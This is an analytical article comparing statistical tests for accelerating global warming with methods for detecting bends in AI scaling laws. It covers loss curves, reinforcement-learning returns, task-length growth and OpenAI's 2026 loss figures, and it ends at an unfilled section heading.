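Even with 2024 added, the original temperatures did not show a speed-up with 95% confidence. In the adjusted temperatures, the same kind of test found a bend in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records. The warming rate rose from just under 0.2 °C per decade to between 0.34 and 0.42 °C. The adjustment lowers the temperature for 2024, so the result isn't just due to El Niño heat that year. But without 2023 and 2024, only the NASA and NOAA records reach 95% confidence.

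The delay formula shows why the adjustment allows much earlier detection. If warming speeds up from 0.20 to 0.35 °C per decade after 43 years of data at the slower rate, and yearly noise is about 0.1 °C, the change takes about 14 years to reach three standard errors. With half the noise, it takes about 8 years. A bend in early 2014 would therefore be detectable around 2022 with the lower noise, instead of around 2028, which fits what Foster and Rahmstorf found with and without their adjustment.

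### Objections to the adjustment

The argument has since moved from the statistical test to the temperature adjustment. In Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the Beaulieu study, still sees no statistical evidence of a speed-up. He objects that Foster and Rahmstorf treated the adjusted temperatures as measurements, leaving out the uncertainty in the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, makes the same criticism, although he considers the methods generally sound. In the climate models he examined, the average trend rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, but individual simulations vary so much that the ranges of trends for the two periods overlap. Even if the models are right about the speed-up, Earth's single temperature record might not show it clearly.

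Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that their adjustment may leave some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 in the data. Their volcanic series ends in September 2012, and they set it to zero after that, so the adjustment doesn't account for eruptions during the supposed speed-up. This probably matters little, since no eruption in those years approached the size of Pinatubo in 1991. The adjustment may have changed the size of the bend as well as the noise. HadCRUT's recent warming rate is 0.34 °C per decade after adjustment, compared with the 0.29 °C that Beaulieu and colleagues found without it, though the newer figure also includes another year of data.

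*Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) reports divided reactions from other climate scientists. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth called removing El Niño's influence "more of an art than a science" and doubted that the underlying rate was as high as 0.35 °C per decade. Michael Mann saw no evidence of any acceleration in the past ten years. Claudie Beaulieu found it reassuring that all five records agreed, but warned that the acceleration might prove temporary. The agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because all five records share the same run of warm and cool years. Comparing them mainly guards against measurement errors.

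### When the alarm would have sounded

One way to meet Lund's objection is to estimate the trend and the sources of noise together, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Vera-Valdés (2026) did this in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, with El Niño and sunspots as the sources of noise. He tested for a gradual upward curve rather than a sudden bend, and repeated the test for every month from 1990 to 2025, using only the data up to that month. Because this makes 432 tests per record, he also calculated a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

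| Record | Significant from, by the ordinary threshold | First alarm, by the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GISTEMP | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | none by end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | none by end of 2025 |

Each of the three alarms in the last column came about ten and a half years after Foster and Rahmstorf's estimated date for the bend in that record. An analyst using the ordinary threshold would have declared a speed-up six to seven and a half years sooner, but with a much higher risk of a false alarm. Without the adjustments for El Niño and the Sun, no record would have crossed the stricter threshold in any month.

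This also explains most of the apparent contradiction between the earlier studies. Beaulieu and colleagues used unadjusted data that ended in 2023, when even the adjusted records had only just begun to show a speed-up. However, Vera-Valdés's results still depend on the modelling choice to start the data in 1970, as a different starting year changes which records trigger an alarm.

### Agreement on a speed-up, but not on its size

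Vera-Valdés also proves that a test for a bend will eventually find one in a trend that curves smoothly. The date of 2013 or 2014 may therefore not mark any event. The estimate of the current warming rate also depends heavily on the shape the analyst assumes. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, let the rate change continuously, again estimating it together with the noise. They find significant average acceleration since 2015 in all five records. That start year is close to the bend others had already found in the same data, so the result is not fully independent confirmation.

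| Analysis | Assumed shape of the trend | Current rate (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Vera-Valdés | Curve whose acceleration fades | 0.25–0.28 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | Curve with constant acceleration | 0.25–0.29 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | Two joined lines | 0.34–0.42 |
| Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés | Continuously changing rate | about 0.47 |

All four rates are above the old 0.2 °C per decade, but the highest is nearly twice the lowest. Models that can follow the last few years more closely give higher estimates, and those are also the years in which any leftover El Niño heat would distort the estimates most.

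Analysts can also reduce noise by choosing a different series. Responding to Beaulieu's study for the Science Media Centre in 2024, one expert pointed out that satellite and ocean measurements already showed the Earth gaining heat at an increasing rate. These measurements fluctuate less from year to year than surface temperature, and they don't need the kind of El Niño correction that Lund disputes. However, they measure how fast heat is building up, so an analyst needs a physical argument to infer faster surface warming from them.

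Another option is to look at smaller regions, because a global average mixes places where warming is speeding up with places where it is not. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) divided the globe into 2,592 cells and calculated the probability of acceleration in each. With data from 1970 to 1990, this probability exceeded 90% in 13.6% of cells, mostly at high latitudes. With data up to the present, it exceeded 90% in 39.7% of cells. The early figure is weak evidence, since about 10% of cells would pass that threshold by chance if no region were accelerating. The later figure is much harder to explain by chance, but by then some global records also showed the speed-up.

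## Scaling experiments: whether loss keeps falling as compute grows

AI developers can run experiments, while climate researchers have one planet and must wait a year for each new yearly average. Developers train many small models, measure how the loss falls as compute grows, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger model they have not yet trained. If that model's loss lands on the curve, the scaling law has held at the new scale. If it lands well above the curve, the law may have bent, but a badly fitted curve would give the same result.

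### How a scaling experiment works

1. The researchers fix a recipe, which covers the model's design, the mix of training text and rules for adjusting the settings as models grow.
2. They train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and measure each one's pretraining loss.
3. They fit a formula to the results.
4. They use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger run, then carry out that run and compare.

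The most widely used formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Their sum is the reducible loss. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

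Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that developers should double the training text whenever they double the model's size. To fit the formula, they searched for the five constants that brought its predictions closest to the measured losses. They measured error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in direct proportion to large ones, so a single failed run has less influence on the fit. Such a search can stop before it finds the best constants, so the standard procedure starts it from 4,500 different points and keeps the best result.

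Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a formula with no floor, which implies that loss would eventually fall to zero. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between larger models and more text. Later researchers traced such discrepancies to details like how each group counted operations and parameters (Mlodozeniec and Frei, *Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that Hoffmann's main advice holds when the analysis is changed.

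### Shrinking gains in an unbroken law

If developers split compute C optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With Hoffmann's fitted values of α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, the combined exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.155, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. The table starts from a floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of 0.40.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
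|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.40 | 2.09 | – |
| 10× | 0.28 | 1.97 | 0.12 |
| 100× | 0.20 | 1.89 | 0.08 |
| 1,000× | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.06 |

The gain halves between the first increase and the third, even though the law has not changed. A chart of total loss will therefore seem to level off under any law with a floor. To look for a bend, an analyst has to subtract the floor and plot the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of compute, which gives a straight line if the law is unbroken.

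This check depends on knowing the floor, which nobody can measure directly. The next table compares four laws that agree exactly on the first two runs.

| Compute | Floor 1.69, unbroken | Floor 1.69, exponent halves after 10× | Floor 1.85, unbroken | Floor 1.50, unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.090 | 2.090 | 2.090 | 2.090 |
| 10× | 1.970 | 1.970 | 1.970 | 1.970 |
| 100× | 1.886 | 1.924 | 1.910 | 1.874 |
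| 1,000× | 1.827 | 1.886 | 1.880 | 1.798 |
| 10,000× | 1.786 | 1.854 | 1.865 | 1.738 |

If the true law is the unbroken one in the first column of losses, an analyst who assumes a floor of 1.50 expects a loss of 1.798 from the 1,000× run, gets 1.827 and wrongly reports a slowdown. If the exponent halves instead, an analyst who assumes a floor of 1.85 finds every result within 0.015 of an unbroken curve and misses the bend.

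### A corrected floor

Researchers usually estimate the floor along with the other constants. Hoffmann's estimate was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs by reading the positions and colours of points in one of Hoffmann's charts. When they refitted the formula to these results, the estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

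Hoffmann's search stopped too early because the program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the search ended at a mediocre fit. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

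Extending the original fit (without the rounding) and the corrected one, with compute divided in the way each considers best, gives these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 1.91 |

The original and corrected fits are almost identical up to 10²¹ FLOP and then separate. If a 10²⁵ FLOP model landed exactly on the corrected curve, someone using the original curve would think it had performed like a model with a fifteenth of the compute. It would wrongly look as if scaling had failed badly.

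### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Some forecasts have been very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page for one of the open Delphi models, reports that researchers used small runs to predict the loss of a run with 300 times as much compute. They registered the forecast in advance, and it came within 0.2% of the actual loss. On a curve like Hoffmann's, that error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 10%. Any important bend within that range would have caused a larger error.

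Mlodozeniec and Frei show why one successful prediction does not guarantee the next. They fitted the Hoffmann formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including Delphi's. They then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well, and compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the set of runs, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

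Part of this disagreement comes from poor searches, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better searches would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the full range of predictions from good fits. Their method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error any curve in each box could have. It discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the rest into smaller ones. Finding the exact range for the full five-constant formula still takes too much computation, so the true disagreement may be wider than they found.

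The formula may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the two penalties to an extra power, which lets size and data interact. When the training runs covered only part of the grid of sizes and data amounts, the change cut the error of distant predictions on one dataset from 9.8 to 1.6, on the paper's scale. With runs across the full grid, the error barely changed. So when experiments are sparse, a formula with the wrong shape can make an unbroken law appear to bend.

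In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% confidence intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at scales beyond the fitted data. Analysts who report a bend whenever a result falls outside such an interval will raise many more false alarms than they intend. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, measurement and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check those conclusions.

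### Broken scaling laws

Some scaling curves really do bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for this. With a single break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the quantity that grows (such as compute or data), and a is the limit that y approaches. On a chart with logarithmic axes, y − a falls with slope c₀ at first and with slope c₀ + c₁ after the break. The constant b sets the starting height, d is the value of x at the break, and f controls how gradual the break is. Each further break adds another bracket to the formula.

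Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to published results, leaving out the largest runs. Their formula predicted those runs best on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the best of the simpler ones did so on 14% and 10%. However, most of these fits included data from around the break, so they show that the formula can follow a bend once it has begun.

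Predicting a break from earlier points is much harder. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the later results only by including runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at the break.

The reason follows from the formula. The next table shows how far the curve has fallen below its earlier trend line, both before and at a break that steepens the slope by one (c₁ = 1).

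| Value of f | At a tenth of d | At half of d | At d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual) | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 3% | 19% |
| 0.1 (sharp) | almost nothing | 0.01% | 7% |

A gradual break affects the data long before the break itself, so enough careful measurements could reveal it. A sharp break changes the curve by only a hundredth of a percent when the developer is halfway to it, and no realistic training run is consistent enough to show a change that small. For pretraining loss, a developer who increases compute tenfold at a time could skip the range where the warning appears.

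### From loss to benchmark scores

Even if loss keeps falling as predicted, performance on the tasks people care about may not improve with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a smooth loss turns into an erratic score on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. A larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model picks the wrong answer. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

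Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other answer choices, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute, using

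−log Q = A/C^α.

The researchers adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing. After fitting the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, they predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on school mathematics. A broken scaling law, which has more constants to fit, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks, so allowing for a break gave no clear advantage when extrapolating this fairly short distance.

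Individual tasks vary more. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that scores on some tasks level off or even fall as models grow. The paper describes a neural network trained to predict a model's scores from its earlier results and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for S-shaped scaling laws.

Errors are larger when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted formulas to the older of 38 models and predicted how the best of the newer ones would score on six benchmarks. They predicted scores both directly and through a general capability score that combines several benchmarks.

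| Forecast | What it uses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute, with one training recipe | 2 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Compute, across developers | 12 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date, across developers | 12–13 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date, then general capability score | 8 points |

The top row is an average error, while the others are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large misses. This difference explains only a small part of the gap. If a benchmark score has been rising 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute and the gain then halves, the score will be 7.5 points below the earlier trend after one more tenfold increase. A developer with its own controlled experiments would probably notice that shortfall, but an outsider comparing different companies' models could not distinguish it from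 ordinary forecasting error.

An outsider can learn more by tracking the best scores at each level of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of openly available models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to the models from one period and checked how many of the next period's models exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. This check is fairly loose, since a share of 4% would have passed. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. Better training methods were still raising scores at a fixed amount of pretraining compute, so a chart of mathematics scores over time would mix the returns to compute with progress in methods.

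### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

Developers can also spend compute on RL or on inference (running the finished model). Reasoning models, which are trained with RL, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and more inference compute allows longer chains.

In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning (RL) compute from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart, the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more RL compute, which is the square of the 100-fold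 increase needed for inference compute.

The charts roughly support this figure, giving a factor between about 4,000 and 11,000 depending on which chart one uses and whether one assumes a straight line or an S-curve. Ord's next argument is more speculative. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times more inference has about the same effect as 100 times more pretraining, which was roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching one such increase in pretraining would take a million times more RL compute.

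Scaling up RL was nevertheless worthwhile at first, because developers had used so little compute on it. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025 and that other developers were close behind.

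He also argued that most of the gain from RL comes from making longer reasoning useful. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumed it was built on and separated the improvement at equal answer length from the improvement due to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points |
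| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams) | 4 points | 45 points |

This affects cost because a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. But the evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, and a developer could later train a model to reach the same answers in fewer steps.

The best evidence against treating these returns as fixed comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, they found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-curve:

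R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

R₀ is the starting score, M is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The ceiling depended on the training method. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and used it to correctly predict the result at 100,000 hours.

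These results are compatible with Ord's argument, which was about what developers gain by adding chips alone. They show that the slope he described is specific to the methods of 2024 and 2025, and that a better method can improve results at every level of compute. Some of his critics add that RL can be valuable without improving general ability, because models that learn enough specialised skills might learn to prepare training material for new jobs themselves.

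Nobody knows how far the RL curves extend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The two laws are easy to confuse near the middle of the S-curve. With B = 0.5, a straight line drawn through the midpoint differs from the curve by less than 3% of the total gain after a tenfold increase in compute, but is too high by 17% of the total gain after a hundredfold increase. Developers may therefore see no sign of the ceiling until a run has used many times more compute than the experiments used to plan it.

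Reinforcement learning (RL) may not follow a single scaling law. Unlike in pretraining, where the text stays the same, a model's actions in RL determine what it learns from next. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted scaling laws to agents learning to play the survival game Craftax. The fits were accurate, but the best achievable performance did not follow one log-linear law throughout training. The paper argues against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment.

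### Small gains per step and longer tasks

Diminishing returns on short tests may be compatible with rapid progress on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. The length of task it completes with probability s is therefore

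H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Task length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the achievable task ten times longer. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length. Task length can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate, as METR reports for its time horizon, while accuracy per step rises slowly towards 100%.

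The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

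Accuracy fell because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long, correct record but were just as vulnerable to a record full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

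Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers leading models could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% success. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If the formula applied exactly, their per-step accuracies would be 99.99% and 99.95%. A test of single steps would need tens of thousands of questions to distinguish the two models reliably, so an analyst looking for a bend would do better to measure the length of task a model can complete.

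The argument shows that a flattening accuracy score need not mean slower progress, but not that more compute will keep quickly increasing the length of tasks models can complete. Suppose the error rate per step fell by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in Hoffmann's law. Doubling the task length would then take almost 90 times as much compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, task length would grow by only 28% a year, whereas METR measured more than threefold yearly growth from 2019 to 2025. Better methods, RL and longer reasoning would have to account for most of the difference, unless errors on real tasks fall much faster with compute than the loss does.

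The error rate per step could also have a floor. If a model's error rate could never fall below one in 1,000 steps, the longest task it could complete half the time would stop growing at 693 steps, however much compute its developer added. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes could exceed that limit. Sinha and colleagues did not measure the effect of such corrections, because they counted a task as failed after the first wrong total.

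## The reported stall in pretraining and the loss figures published in 2026

Academic researchers publish the results of their scaling experiments, but the companies with the largest models kept their loss figures private until November 2026. For two years, outsiders had to judge whether pretraining had stalled from anonymous remarks, product launches and estimates of how many chips each company owned. OpenAI's figures showed that its loss had changed little between early 2023 and late 2025, and had since begun to fall quickly.

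### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next large models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes these reports. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google staff described disappointing progress on the next Gemini despite more data and computing power. Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, and anonymous sources there thought the model's performance did not match its size and cost.

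The employees also described a shortage of training text. The companies had already used most of the good material on the web, and text written by AI models was a poor substitute. OpenAI found that training Orion on such text made it too much like the company's earlier models.

The Orion report is less alarming when compared with what an unbroken scaling law predicts. Each full step in the GPT series had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so a half-step would use about ten times as much. In the earlier example based on Hoffmann's law, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.06, although the law has not changed. The last three-quarters of any training run amount to only a fourfold increase in compute, which under the same law removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. Staff who expected another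 leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if the scaling law had held.

Company leaders disagreed publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a rival laboratory, thought an age of discovery had replaced the age of scaling.

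### GPT-4.5 and a smaller GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 followed that summer. If it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which made it the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Many observers took this as confirmation that scaling was over.

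Transformer gives two other reasons for the smaller model. One was a shortage of chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025 and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, while the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

The other reason was that reasoning models offered similar gains for far less money. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was not dead but on hold until the cheap gains from reasoning ran out. If he was right, a company could stop enlarging its pretraining runs even if the returns from larger runs had not changed.

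### How much compute had developers added?

Testing whether extra compute still improves models requires models trained with much more of it than GPT-4, the natural baseline. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run would use about fifty times as much.

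Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, thinks that pretraining compute never stopped growing but the public saw little of the effect. Through 2024, companies released almost no models with much more pretraining than GPT-4, and used their advances mainly to cut costs. In his view, the first models made more capable by extra pretraining were Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. He estimates that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, and that models of 2028–2030 might use 900 times as much.

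These estimates, and the first 10²⁷ FLOP run that Josh You expects in 2027, imply the following growth rates, measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Basis | Growth per year | Slope (OOM per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend for leading language models | 5× | 0.70 |
| Nesov, GPT-4 to late 2025 | 2.2–2.7× | 0.33–0.44 |
| Josh You, first 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2027 | 2.2–2.8× | 0.35–0.44 |
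| Nesov, GPT-4 to 2028–2030 | 2.6–3.9× | 0.42–0.59 |

Nesov estimates that pretraining compute after GPT-4 grew about half as fast, on a log scale, as Epoch AI's trend for training compute. Part of the gap may come from using GPT-4 as the baseline. If GPT-4 was unusually large for its date, growth measured from it will look slow, just as warming did when measured from the hot year of 1998.

Toby Ord puts less weight on the supply of chips. He thinks extra pretraining is losing its practical value whether or not the scaling laws hold. GPT-4.5 fits his view well, because its loss improved as expected and customers still preferred other models. But it is the only model from before late 2025 that clearly tested this view, and its competitors had benefited from better training methods and RL. xAI's Grok 4 is a weaker second case. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any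 earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed xAI's training methods.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of the intelligence in AI systems comes from training a compressor, a program that predicts data well enough to store it in less space. He proposes that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

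OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own internal codebase. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* explains why the company had already adopted this kind of test for GPT-4.5. Training data from the web often includes public test questions, so high scores may reflect memorization. OpenAI kept its test code out of the training data to avoid this.

The table uses values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and the last column shows how much storage a compressor built on the model would need.

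| Model or milestone | Loss | Probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

Losses did not fall steadily between the second and third rows. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. An unreleased internal OpenAI model scored even better.

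GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat stretch. thezvi attributes this to its size and notes that it scored about the same as GPT-5.5. The large training run that prompted the reports of a stall had therefore made OpenAI's models better at predicting code, reaching a loss in February 2025 that no mainline OpenAI model matched until 2026.

OpenAI's products improved greatly while loss was flat, because RL improved them in ways that loss does not measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses by studying open-weight reasoning models. Capability scores rose 52% as fast among models with equal loss as among the best of these models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other training data. He does not know whether it applies to closed models such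 as OpenAI's, where almost all the progress between 2023 and late 2025 seems to have come without better loss.

### METR's two-line fit

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain plotted the 13 models' losses against their release dates and fitted two joined lines, the segmented regression described earlier. The fit puts the break in February 2026:

loss = a − 0.022 · t − 0.134 · max(0, t − T).

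Here t is time in years, T is the date of the break and a is the starting level. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before T and by 0.022 + 0.134 = 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so that model's very low loss did not steepen the second line.

METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll. The ratio is this uncertain partly because its denominator, the earlier decline, is small. At the same recent pace, the ratio would be ten if the earlier decline had been 0.016 a year instead of 0.022, and four if it had been 0.039.

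A straight line also fits the years before the break poorly. The first line falls by about 0.07 between GPT-3.5's launch in November 2022 and February 2026, but the loss had already fallen by 0.08 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The line averages a steep early drop with a long flat stretch, so the series arguably contains two bends, a slowdown after GPT-4 and a speed-up in 2026.

Measured by release dates, loss fell by about 0.28 a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly twice the pace of 2026. Release dates are a crude guide over such a short interval, because companies often hold a finished model for months. Still, the recent decline is fast compared with 2023–2025, but not clearly the fastest OpenAI has achieved.

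### Is the break statistically secure?

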